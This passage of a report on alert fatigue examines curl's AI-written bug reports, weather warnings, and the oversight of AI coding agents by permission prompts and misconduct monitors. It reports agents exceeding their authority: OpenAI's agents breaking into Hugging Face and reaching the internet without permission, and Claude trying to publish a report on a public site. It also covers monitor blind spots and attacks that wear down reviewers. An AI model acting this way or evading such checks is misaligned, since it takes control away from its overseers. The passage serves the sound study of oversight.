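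| October 2026 | About ten a day at the peak | Typically accurate | Moves minor reports into public view |

Better AI probably explains most of the improvement in the reports. Stenberg thinks so too. Asked what had changed, he replied, posting as bagder, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed." Ending the bounty could also have improved the reports by driving away people who sent slop for money. But in an informal poll, people from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they saw the same trend, and it is unlikely that all of them had just ended a bounty.

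By May the team was under more pressure than ever. Stenberg was working longer hours and his wife had begun to worry, according to a post quoted by Willison (2026). The project then announced that it would accept no vulnerability reports in July, except from customers with paid support contracts. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *curl summer of bliss* that in an emergency, "we get to read about it in August."

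This is an unusually clear case of fatigue without a cry-wolf effect. The team stopped responding for a month even though the share of false reports had fallen, as the total number of reports rose. Better reports may have added to the workload, because a plausible report takes hours or days to assess, while an experienced programmer sometimes needs only minutes to dismiss one that cites an invented function.

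Some of the reports were important despite the pause. By September 2026, curl had published 45 vulnerabilities that year and had at least 20 more waiting, according to Stenberg's weekly letter of 18 September. In May he had projected 55 for the whole year. Curl brought forward its next release because one report revealed a significant flaw, according to Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026).

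In October the curl team changed its rules so that reporters would post flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess them. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) attributes the change to the number of reports, not their quality. Over 90% of recent submissions had fallen below high severity. The change spreads the work among more people, but it also exposes some real flaws to attackers before a fix is ready.

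#### Most were bugs, but few were vulnerabilities

In late October curl joined a free scanning service run by the AI company Anthropic. On 5 November it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one e-mail. The maintainers reviewed them all and confirmed five (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). Another 36 were bugs that didn't threaten security, and three weren't bugs at all. The last report was wrong, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it warned of.

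As with tornado warnings, the false alarm rate depends on what counts as the event. Of the 45 reports, 40 (89%) did not describe a vulnerability, but only four (9%) failed to identify any real problem. Curl had also recently tightened its definition of a vulnerability, so the confirmed share was lower than it would have been a year earlier.

Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but labeled bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. He wrote that the project might reconsider taking part because the findings were so trivial. A scanner can therefore lose users by exaggerating how serious its findings are, even if almost all of them are real.

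The curl project also learned that a scan with no findings is weak evidence that code is secure. On 24 August Stenberg wrote that two leading AI scanners, from Anthropic and OpenAI, were finding nothing more. The next day he posted that a third, from the company Aisle, had produced 29 reports. Fort (2026) says in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* that six were genuine vulnerabilities. Fort works for Aisle and has an interest in the comparison, but if even one was genuine, both of the other scanners had missed something.

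### Did trust return?

Stenberg's opinion of AI reports recovered within months after the reports improved. In October he wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that they were typically accurate and that he no longer called them slop. The team also reopened its HackerOne page, added AI tools to check its own code, and asked Anthropic to scan the code, which led to 45 more reports. The team probably trusted at least some AI-written reports, since it asked for more.

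This recovery may have been easier than most because curl's maintainers kept reading reports during the worst months and could see them improve. Someone who ignores every alert would not notice that the alerts had got better. The maintainers also had to keep reading, partly because some of them sell support contracts that require secure releases, so their continued attention is weaker evidence of trust than it would be if they had been free to ignore the reports.

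curl has also kept some of its old defences. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, it still offers no rewards and asks people not to paste in long AI-generated explanations, perhaps more to avoid attracting even more reports than out of distrust.

Outsiders seem to be changing their minds more slowly. Stenberg writes that many users still believe invented reports are flooding the project, and some advise him to ignore anything written with AI. This is only his impression, but it is plausible, because the maintainers learn within days whether a report was right, while most users probably remember the headlines from January. When a source improves, the people who check its work may trust it again long before everyone else does.

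The evidence from curl covers one project and comes almost entirely from one person's writing. Hospital records could provide a better test. The four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied replaced Epic's old sepsis model with one whose alerts were roughly twice as likely to be true, and changed nothing else about how alerts reached clinicians. Their records could show whether clinicians then responded to more alerts, and how many months that took.

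## People who oversee AI agents: permission prompts and misconduct monitors

A programmer working with an AI agent may have to approve dozens or hundreds of its actions in a day, while curl's maintainers can spend hours on a single doubtful report. When experimenters slipped a dangerous command into an approval request, only about one tester in seven refused it, and late in long sessions only about one in twenty did. An automated check blocked nearly nine in ten of the same commands.

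OpenAI uses a monitor to read its own coding agents' work, and staff review what it flags. In five months the monitor raised about 1,000 moderate alerts and none at the highest level. People can handle that many alerts, but something serious could still have happened without triggering a highest-level alert.

### Asking before an action, or checking afterwards

Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, for a long time asked for the user's approval by default before running a command or changing a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In some of the company's other apps, users can choose "always allow", "needs approval" or "block" for each kind of action, according to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*. For example, a user might let the agent read their calendar freely but require approval for every invitation it sends.

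With a misconduct monitor, the agent keeps working and staff see only the cases the monitor flags. OpenAI's monitor checks actions after the fact, though a faster version could eventually check them beforehand, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. A monitor interrupts people much less often than a permission prompt, which interrupts the user every time, but its alert may come after harm that a prompt could have prevented.

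A permission prompt also differs from a siren or a sepsis alert because no detector has found anything wrong. The agent sends the same kind of prompt before running a routine test as before deleting a database, so the person has to spot any problem.

Approving permission prompts without reading them resembles the cry-wolf effect, because someone who has seen a hundred harmless prompts assumes the next one is probably harmless too. The term doesn't quite fit, though, because that person isn't disbelieving an alarm.

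### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, whom the company hired through a research vendor. They coded in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did not run the dangerous command.

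The study compared the testers with auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of them. The published counts are enough to fill in a complete table.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
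| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Judging by the middle column, these testers would probably have been a poor backup for the classifier. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier allowed, or 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. Using both checks would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, hardly more than the classifier alone. But people might read commands more carefully than these testers did if they saw only the few that a classifier was unsure about.

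Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's refusal rate did not change with session length.

The drop looks like fatigue, but it could also reflect differences between testers, since each saw only one dangerous command. Someone who clicks quickly gets through more prompts in an hour, so the testers who saw the command after many prompts may have included more people who were careless from the start. Randomizing how many prompts each tester answered before the dangerous one would largely solve this problem, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the experimenters did this.

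It would also help to know how often testers refused harmless commands. In ordinary use, people refuse 3% of Claude Code's prompts. If the testers refused harmless prompts at that rate, their sensitivity (*d′*) was about 0.9 early in a session and 0.2 late in one. The deliberately weak collision alert in Wickens and Colcombe's experiments had a *d′* of about 1.3. The comparison is rough because real users refuse commands for many reasons besides danger. But the testers' late-session refusal rate of 5% is so close to 3% that they may hardly have been reading the commands by then.

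#### How far the result applies to real projects

The testers had little to lose, because the worst they could do was damage a practice environment. A developer who approves the wrong command on a real project could destroy months of work. Some testers may have noticed the command and decided, correctly, that it couldn't hurt anyone. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful.

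The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many dangerous commands developers stop on their own projects. The comparison with the classifier is more robust, because even if developers stopped these commands at four times the testers' rate, they would stop only 54% of them.

The commands were also "clearly dangerous", so the study doesn't show how well either would handle a command that is harmful only in context. For example, a developer may know that a folder with a dull name holds the only copy of something important. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, since it published the study to justify making auto mode the default. A classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%, so the tested classifier's false alarms matter as much as the dangerous commands it catches.

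### Rare targets are easy to miss

People might approve a dangerous command because they are fatigued, but also because such commands are rare. People searching for something miss it more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for tools in cluttered images, a simplified version of screening luggage at an airport. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

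In later experiments, Wolfe's team found that when targets were rare, people were readier to answer "nothing there" but no worse at telling targets from other objects. In signal detection terms, their threshold rose but their sensitivity stayed the same. "Nothing there" is nearly always the right answer when targets are rare, but a baggage screener who gives it wrongly could miss a bomb.

Each tester in Anthropic's study encountered one dangerous command in a session. Most developers presumably encounter them far less often, so the prevalence effect would make them worse at noticing one, although the higher stakes would help. The comparison with luggage screening is loose, because a screener has to find an object hidden among others. A permission prompt shows the user the dangerous command directly, so the more likely mistake is not reading it at all.

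Rarity could also explain why testers refused fewer commands later in a session. A tester has a much better idea of how rare dangerous commands are after fifty harmless prompts than after five. Fatigue would cause the same decline. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by giving everyone the same number of prompts but making dangerous commands more common for some testers.

If rarity is the main problem, showing people fewer prompts won't solve it unless the remaining ones are riskier. Wolfe's team had some success with short practice periods in which targets were common and people learned at once whether they were right. This practice helped people keep a better threshold when targets became rare again. A company could try something similar by planting fake dangerous prompts and telling users immediately when they approve one, but the fakes would add to the interruptions.

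Approving a command without reading it is sometimes reasonable. Suppose that reading a command properly takes ten seconds and one command in 10,000 is dangerous. A developer who reads every command then spends about 28 hours reading for each dangerous one. That is worthwhile if the dangerous command would delete a company's customer records, but not if it would only overwrite a scratch file. The prompt looks the same in both cases, so the developer has to read it to tell which it is.

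### What users do on their own projects

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic says this high rate suggests that many users approve by reflex, but the rate alone is weak evidence of that. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who refused exactly the dangerous ones would approve 99.9%. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* quotes an earlier figure of 93%. Users may have become less careful since then, but the rate could also have risen because the agent improved or different people were using it.

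Users behave very differently when Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task. They reject 39% of these plans, so they do exercise judgement when they have something substantial to judge. Anthropic says users most want a say in overall strategy.

But a plan is a different kind of request from a command. A user may reject a plan because they prefer another design, so the 39% doesn't show that users would spot a dangerous step. Reviewing a plan also can't catch steps that the agent improvises later. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude then tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, which the classifier blocked. A user who had reviewed a plan to upload the report to the internal drive would have had no reason to reject it.

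Many users have given the agent broad permission in advance. Anthropic published these figures for June 2026:

- 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. The company counts 5% who allowed every command and another 43% who allowed anything run through a language such as Python, which in practice is almost as broad.
- The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.
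- 62% of users had at some time switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands.
- 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

A blanket rule is like turning off emergency alerts on a phone. The user loses the chance to notice an alarming command, and the rule still applies when the agent moves on to riskier work. The 97% figure also leaves out everyone who no longer gets prompts because of such rules. If the most impatient users have stopped seeing prompts, those who still see them are probably more careful than average.

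Some users may have made a sensible choice. A developer who runs the agent in a sealed-off environment with nothing valuable in it has little reason to approve each command. The figures don't separate these people from those who let an agent run commands on a company's servers without approval.

#### Harm in flagged sessions

To find out whether manual approval prevents harm in practice, Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A language model rated each session from 0 to 10 on how serious the harm was, with 7 for damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and from 0 to 10 on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode.

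This agrees with the experiment but is much weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode. Anthropic still recommends that users review actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. If users follow that advice, manual sessions will include more of the work that could cause serious damage.

The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flag an auto-mode session in which the classifier stopped something bad, that session adds to the number of flagged sessions without adding any harm, which makes auto mode look safer. A fairer test would randomly assign users to a mode and count serious harm in all their sessions.

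### Experienced users approve less but interrupt more

A user can supervise an agent by approving each action, or by letting it work, watching what it does and stepping in when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people move toward the second approach as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

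More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking every step to monitoring the work and intervening when needed. If so, the rise in automatic approval partly reflects better-directed attention and not just complacency.

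That is plausible, and it usefully qualifies the approval figures, because users can't interrupt an agent they aren't watching. But the reasons for interrupting make the evidence less reassuring. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% of interruptions were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other common reasons were that users had enough help already, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but stopping a dangerous action is not among the common reasons listed, so users may be watching for bad code and still miss a dangerous command.

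A person can easily follow the median turn, which lasts about 45 seconds. But in about one in a thousand turns, the agent worked for more than 45 minutes, and few people will watch a screen for that long. An interruption has to come before any harm that the user can't reverse. For most actions, a late interruption still does some good, since only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible in data from other companies' agents that use Claude.

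The growth in both numbers may not be entirely due to learning. The study covers users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by its publication had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have used automatic approval more often from the start. Anthropic adds that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and that its default settings lead beginners to approve each action individually. Among Anthropic's own staff, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

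The agent can also decide when to ask the user for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. A question that appears only when the agent is uncertain is more informative than a prompt before every command. But this approach depends on the agent recognizing its own mistakes. An agent that thinks a live database is a test copy has no reason to ask before deleting it.

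### A monitor that has never sounded its loudest alarm

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the system had checked tens of millions of records of agents' work in five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the monitor. No real conversation reached the top severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as an agent scheming coherently against the people it works for.

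A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, which is a light load for the reviewers. An agent's work set off an alert at most once in 10,000 records. At that rate, people can read each case properly, and they are unlikely to develop the kind of fatigue that Claude Code's users face. The monitor does most of the checking that permission prompts require of people.

The drawback is that oversight now depends on how much the monitor misses. If it catches each serious incident with probability *d*, and *k* such incidents happen, the chance of no top-level alert is (1 − *d*)^*k*. The table gives the largest *k* for which that chance is still at least 5%.

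| Chance of catching a serious incident | Incidents that could plausibly go unnoticed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 1% | 298 |

Five months without an alert is good evidence of no misconduct if the monitor is good but almost none if it is bad, and the lack of alerts doesn't show which it is. The table also overstates the chance of catching at least one incident, because it treats incidents as independent. If they resemble one another, a monitor that misses one will probably miss the rest.

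As with the example monitor at the start, random checks of records that raised no alert would rarely find a miss. If 20 million such records contained 28 serious incidents, a team that read 1,000 random records a day would come across one about every two years, and would still have to recognize it.

OpenAI also checks for misses using employees' own reports of bad behaviour by agents. The company says the monitor had flagged every interaction employees reported, along with others they hadn't. This would suggest a high detection rate if employees and the monitor noticed things independently, but employees mostly notice visible problems, such as an agent breaking something or ignoring an instruction. The overlap shows that the monitor catches obvious misbehaviour, and scheming would presumably be harder to see. The number of reports also matters. With ten reports, a monitor that caught only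 three-quarters of such cases would still have had about a 6% chance of catching them all.

Deliberate tests are a better way to estimate the detection rate, because the testers know how many incidents they planted. Counting only the resulting alerts isn't enough, since that leaves out the tests that triggered no alert. Even a complete count would cover only the kinds of misconduct the testers thought of. Tests also give human reviewers some practice with true cases, much like the practice periods in Wolfe's experiments.

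In October 2026, the AI evaluation group METR said a pilot stress test of OpenAI's internal monitoring had found several new vulnerabilities (Claims Journal, *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System*, 2026).

### A true alert that didn't stop the test

A correct alert prevents nothing if the people who receive it decide to carry on. On 27 June 2026, a cybersecurity monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity during a test of its agents. Responders traced the activity to the agents, but on-call staff decided that the test didn't need to stop. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sabin (2026) reports this in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, based on OpenAI's own technical account.

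The responders investigated the alert and found a real cause, so this doesn't look like a cry-wolf effect. They seem to have misjudged how serious the activity was. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test in which trying to get past defences was part of the task, so behaviour that would be alarming elsewhere may have looked normal. Stopping the test also had an obvious downside at the time, while the harm from continuing was uncertain.

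The decision to let the test run looks worse in hindsight than it may have been. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but judging the decision fairly also means counting the similar alerts that turned out to be false alarms. If staff had stopped a test for each false alarm, they might have had good reason to let this one run.

A month before the alert, another team at OpenAI had seen an agent behave in the same way, and had also seen agents access the internet without permission. The alert and these earlier observations were stronger evidence together than either was alone. If the on-call staff didn't know about the earlier observations, telling them might have helped more than a more accurate monitor.

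## Choosing the threshold and form of an AI alert

If OpenAI lowered its monitor's threshold to flag ten times as many conversations, it would probably catch more misconduct, provided staff kept reading every alert as carefully as before. Decision theory gives a simple rule for setting the threshold when its level doesn't affect how people respond to alerts. When false alarms make people respond less, a higher threshold can prevent more harm, but nobody has measured how much higher it should be for people who oversee AI agents. American tornado forecasters raised their warning threshold after 2011 and still can't show whether this saved lives.

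Designers can also change what an alert looks like, explain its errors, or test the monitor and the people who read its alerts. Most of the evidence for these remedies comes from weather warnings and laboratory alarms.

### The cost-loss rule

As explained earlier for alarm operators, acting on an alert is worthwhile on average when *pL* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the probability of danger, *C* is the cost of acting and *L* is the loss that acting prevents. A system that can estimate *p* should therefore use *C*/*L* as its threshold and sound an alert when *p* is greater.

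The ratio can be tiny. If checking an agent's action takes $2 of a programmer's time and a harmful action would do $10,000 of damage, the threshold is a 0.02% chance of harm. About 4,999 in 5,000 alerts right at that threshold would be false, and checking them would still pay for itself.

The ratio also differs between actions. If an action could destroy at most $20 of work, the same $2 check is worthwhile only if the probability of that loss is above 10%. Claude Code's auto mode roughly distinguishes between actions in this way. Edits inside the project folder skip the classifier because programmers can review and undo them later, but Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending code or passwords to outsiders.

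The loss is often hard to price. Ardid and colleagues, who calculated the value of eruption forecasts, note that official estimates of the value of a life range from $2.7 million in New Zealand to $12.5 million in the United States. If deaths make up most of the loss, the American figure would justify closing a volcano at less than a quarter of the eruption probability required under the New Zealand figure.

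### When false alarms reduce the response

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the rule to the fable. When six villagers run to help the shepherd boy, each loses an hour of work worth $10. A wolf would eat about three sheep worth $200 each. *C*/*L* is therefore $60/$600, or 10%, so the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks a wolf is at least 10% likely, even though most of his warnings may then be false. In the fable, though, the villagers stopped coming after two or three false alarms.

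To include this reaction, Roulston and Smith let *q* be the share of people who act on a warning. A warning then costs *qC* + (1 − *q*)*pL* on average. If *q* is fixed, warning is still better than silence exactly when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. So if people ignore half of all warnings whatever the threshold, the best threshold stays the same. It rises only if raising the threshold makes people respond more.

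In their simplest example, forecast probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the share of people who respond equals the threshold *t*. With *c* standing for *C*/*L*, the average cost as a share of *L* is

½ + *tc*(1 − *t*) − ½*t*(1 − *t*²).

This is lowest when 3*t*²/2 − 2*ct* + *c* − ½ = 0. If acting costs almost nothing compared with the loss, the best threshold is 1/√3, or 58%, although the simple rule would put it near zero. For the villagers, with *c* at 0.1, the best threshold is 59%. The UK's Met Office used a threshold of 60% for its early warnings of severe weather, and Roulston and Smith suggest that imperfect compliance could justify a threshold that high.

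With a 10% threshold, only a tenth of the villagers would respond, and by the same formula, warnings would cut the village's costs by 8% compared with having none. With the best threshold, they would cut costs by 34%. If everyone obeyed every warning, a 10% threshold would cut costs by 81%. Raising the threshold therefore recovers some of the savings lost to distrust, but keeping people's trust at a low threshold would save far more.

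These figures depend on an invented link between the threshold and people's response. Roulston and Smith also tried versions in which people were more or less tolerant of false alarms. With *C*/*L* at 0.01 and people only mildly put off by false alarms, raising the threshold to about 30% cut costs by more than half compared with the simple rule. The saving was under 5% when confident forecasts were rare and people were very intolerant of false alarms, because such people respond only to near-certain warnings, which the forecaster can rarely give.

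Monitors for rare misconduct may be in that position too. If so, raising the threshold won't help much, and the designers need a better detector.

### The tornado service's higher threshold

The US National Weather Service made this kind of trade after the tornadoes of spring 2011. Its review of the disaster in Joplin, Missouri, found that frequent sirens had made many residents complacent. Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, found an abrupt change in 2012. The share of tornadoes that forecasters warned of before touchdown fell from 70% in 2011 to 50% by 2016, while the share that never got a warning rose from 21% to 36%. The average lead time of advance warnings fell from 18.8 minutes to 15.6.

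Forecasters' skill, estimated as sensitivity (*d′*), stayed about the same. Changes in the mix of strong and weak tornadoes, which affect how hard tornadoes are to predict, explained less than a tenth of the drop. Nobody was pressing for fewer false alarms in severe thunderstorm warnings, and those warnings showed little or no change in 2012. This is good evidence that forecasters raised their threshold for tornadoes in particular.

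As the false alarm ratio for tornado warnings fell from 73% to 70% between 2011 and 2015, the official detection rate fell from 75% to 58%, according to The Christian Science Monitor. That is a loss of nearly six points of detection for each point off the false alarm ratio, while Brooks and Correia's model predicts about two. The service had also cut the usual length of its warnings from 45 minutes to 30, which would lower detection further.

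James Spann, a television forecaster in Birmingham, Alabama, said he had "no doubt" that false alarms killed people in 2011, when almost 80% of warnings there were false. He was willing to accept shorter notice to get fewer false alarms. But the AccuWeather executive Mike Smith called the fall in accuracy "very, very worrisome" (Claims Journal, 2017). In *The Tornado Warning Mess* (2024), Smith doubted that the public could notice such a small drop in false alarms, and listed five fatal tornadoes from 2023 that had come with poor warnings or none. This list is one-sided evidence, since nobody can list the people who took shelter because they had heard fewer false alarms.

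Cho and Kurdzo's casualty model, described earlier, allows a rough comparison. In that model, cutting the false alarm ratio by three points lowers casualties by about 1.7%, and a warning cuts a tornado's casualties by 55%. If the extra missed tornadoes had been as dangerous as the rest, losing 17 points of detection would have raised casualties by about 16%. For the trade to reduce casualties, the newly missed tornadoes would have to be weak enough to account for less than about 2% of the casualties tornadoes would cause without warnings.

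The missed tornadoes were mostly weak. Brooks and Correia found the largest drop in detection among tornadoes rated EF0 and EF1, which seldom kill. Bewley and colleagues found that the service kept meeting its goal for warning time in tornadoes rated EF3 or higher. But performance fell for big tornadoes as well, according to MPR News' *Why are we less likely to get timely tornado warnings?* (2017), and 2% is a demanding limit. The calculation is evidence against the higher threshold, but it isn't conclusive because the link between false alarms and casualties may not be causal. The shorter notice may have mattered less, because earlier work by Simmons and Sutter found that warning times beyond 15 minutes reduced deaths little or not at all.

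Some local offices seem to have reduced false alarms with little or no loss of warning time. The National Weather Service's *Reduced Tornado Warning False Alarm Rate by 31% Since April 2011* describes the change at its Birmingham office, where Spann said that warning times had dropped only slightly. In Kansas, the false alarm ratio was four points lower in the decade after 2007 than in the decade before, and warnings came slightly earlier. Either better forecasting or storms that were easier to forecast could explain both.

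The service has no official measure of whether its warnings reduce deaths. Bewley and colleagues recommended creating one, and the agency agreed only in part. A company that raises the threshold of an AI monitor could avoid this problem by deciding beforehand how to measure the extra misses and any change in how reviewers respond.

### A worked example with Anthropic's classifier

The classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes-or-no answer and has instructions to block when in doubt. The second reasons about whatever the first flagged before deciding whether to block it. Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorized.

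Suppose the agents take 100,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous, and a person spends 30 seconds reviewing each flag. The first two rows below are Anthropic's results, and the others are calculated from them.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions flagged | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| False alerts | about 8,500 | about 400 |
| Dangerous actions flagged, out of 10 | 9.3 | 8.3 |
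| Share of alerts that are true | 0.1% | 2% |
| Time spent reviewing | 71 hours | 3.4 hours |

If reviewers stopped every dangerous action they saw, using the first stage alone would stop one more dangerous action for about 8,100 extra false alerts, or 67 hours of work. By the cost-loss rule, using it alone is worthwhile if the average dangerous action would do more damage than the cost of those 67 hours.

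But reviewers who face 8,500 false alerts will probably be less careful than reviewers who face 400. The first stage alone flags about 12% more dangers than the two stages together (9.3/8.3 is about 1.12). The stricter filter therefore stops more danger if it raises the share of flagged dangers that reviewers stop by more than about 12%, for example from 50% to just over 56%.

That seems a low bar. In Anthropic's experiment, testers' refusal rate changed by far more than that between the start and end of long sessions. But they were approving unfiltered prompts in a practice environment, so the result may not carry over.

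The 13% break-even point is uncertain because it rests on 52 cases, and the second stage released only five or six dangerous actions that the first had flagged. The break-even point could plausibly lie anywhere between 5% and 30%. On 1,000 invented attempts to steal data, the first stage missed 1.8% and both stages together missed 5.7%, so for those attempts the stricter filter would need to raise the response by only 4% to break even.

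The base rate of 10 in 100,000 is an assumption. It affects how many false alerts reviewers see for each true one, which may affect how they respond, but it doesn't change the break-even point.

The human reviewer is also an assumption. In practice, the classifier returns a blocked action to the agent with a reason, and the agent looks for a safer way. It turns to a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A false alarm usually leads to just one retry by a machine that doesn't get tired, so *C* is very small. Anthropic could therefore use a lower threshold than a system that interrupts people, as long as the agent doesn't find another way to do the same harm.

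#### What a tired reviewer does to the best threshold

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who tires, using 125 agent actions that an AI model scored for risk. Most of the actions were deliberately hard to judge. If the reviewer never tired and a dangerous miss counted up to 50 times as much as a false alarm, the best policy was to send the reviewer almost everything. Turan then assumed that the reviewer was perfect up to a certain number of alerts and became two percentage points less reliable with each further alert, down to a minimum of 20%.

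| Alerts before the reviewer tires | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if all are sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending fewer actions to the reviewer made the system safer in every row, but this follows almost directly from the assumed fatigue, as Turan acknowledges. The levels mean little for ordinary work, where far fewer actions are dangerous. The simulation is still useful because it models alert fatigue, whereas Roulston and Smith modelled a cry-wolf effect.

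Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among many harmless ones. When the system sent 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of getting past the reviewer. When it sent 26%, the attack got past only after the attacker had used about 100 harmless actions. A threshold that produces many false alarms therefore gives attackers a way to wear the reviewer down.

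Reviewers may also check less without being tired or distrustful. In the mathematical model of *Queue & AI* (2026), a reviewer glances at each piece of AI output, estimates the chance of an error, and looks closely only if that chance is high enough. As work piles up, each minute of checking delays other work, so the reviewer needs stronger signs of an error before looking closely. In the cost-loss rule, this is a rise in *C*, which raises the reviewer's own threshold. A lower threshold set by the designer then has little effect.

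A stricter filter can also make the remaining false alerts harder for reviewers to recognize, which the break-even calculation leaves out. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) studied people checking matches made by face recognition software. At the strictest setting, the software made fewer wrong matches, but the share of them that people caught was less than half the share they caught at looser settings. Presumably the easy errors were gone, and the remaining pairs of faces looked very alike. The 400 false alerts that remain after Anthropic's second stage may likewise look more convincing than the 8,500, so reviewers could block a larger share of them by mistake.

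### Which remedies have been tried on AI overseers?

There is little direct evidence for any of the remedies below. The table shows where the support for each one comes from.

| Remedy | Main evidence | Evidence from people overseeing AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Graded levels | Laboratory alarms, with mixed results | Companies use them, but no experiment on their effect |
| Stated probabilities | Weather games and surveys, mostly favourable | None |
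| Explaining false alarms | Research on public warnings | None |
| Planted test cases | Visual search experiments | Used to measure reviewers, but not to keep them alert |
| Audits of unflagged cases | Arithmetic and expert opinion | None |

#### Graded levels

Companies already grade the requests their agents send to people. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a two-level system from Amazon Web Services. In simple cases a person only confirms the action, while in others the person takes control and can change details or add information before the agent continues. Microsoft has argued that agents should send people only actions that are uncertain or could have a large impact.

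The cost-loss rule supports grading alerts by impact, because a larger possible loss justifies acting at a lower probability. Grading by confidence has weaker support. In the operator experiments, an extra "possible danger" level sometimes helped and sometimes only added interruptions. The Singapore report describes designs and companies' arguments for them, but it doesn't show that reviewers catch more when alerts have levels.

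In Turan's study, three AI models, playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer, sorted the 125 actions by risk. The cautious one rated 45 safe and the pragmatic one 87. If people disagree this much, no fixed set of levels will match every reviewer's view of what deserves attention.

#### Stated probabilities

A stated probability lets each person apply their own cost-loss ratio. *Lives Saved versus Time Lost* (Ugarov, 2023) estimated the value of this for tornado warnings, using a survey of about 1,000 people in tornado-prone states. Most said they would act at a 20% chance of a tornado within ten miles, which is lower than the roughly 35% chance an ordinary warning implies for an area that size. Nearly all respondents (95%) gave consistent answers as the probability rose.

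Ugarov concluded that stating probabilities would add $76–139 million a year to the value of the warnings, nearly doubling it. Part of the gain comes from people who lose a lot by sheltering, since they could wait for a higher probability before doing so. But the estimate uses people's answers about imaginary warnings, and Ugarov counted looking for more information as protective action.

The experiments described earlier also mostly favour stating probabilities, but a low probability can reassure people who ought to act. This matters for AI monitors because even after Anthropic's second stage, only 2% of alerts in the example are true. An overseer who sees "2%" might also need to see the possible damage and a recommendation. That combination would be easy to test on people reviewing real agent actions.

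#### Explaining false alarms afterwards

People who understand why a false alarm happened usually respond to the next warning as readily as before, according to *False Alarms and Near Misses* (Mackie, 2023), a briefing note from University College London. The note also advises that explaining false alarms can make people more willing to accept repeated ones. The South Carolinians who evacuated for a second hurricane fit this pattern, since they could see where the first one had gone.

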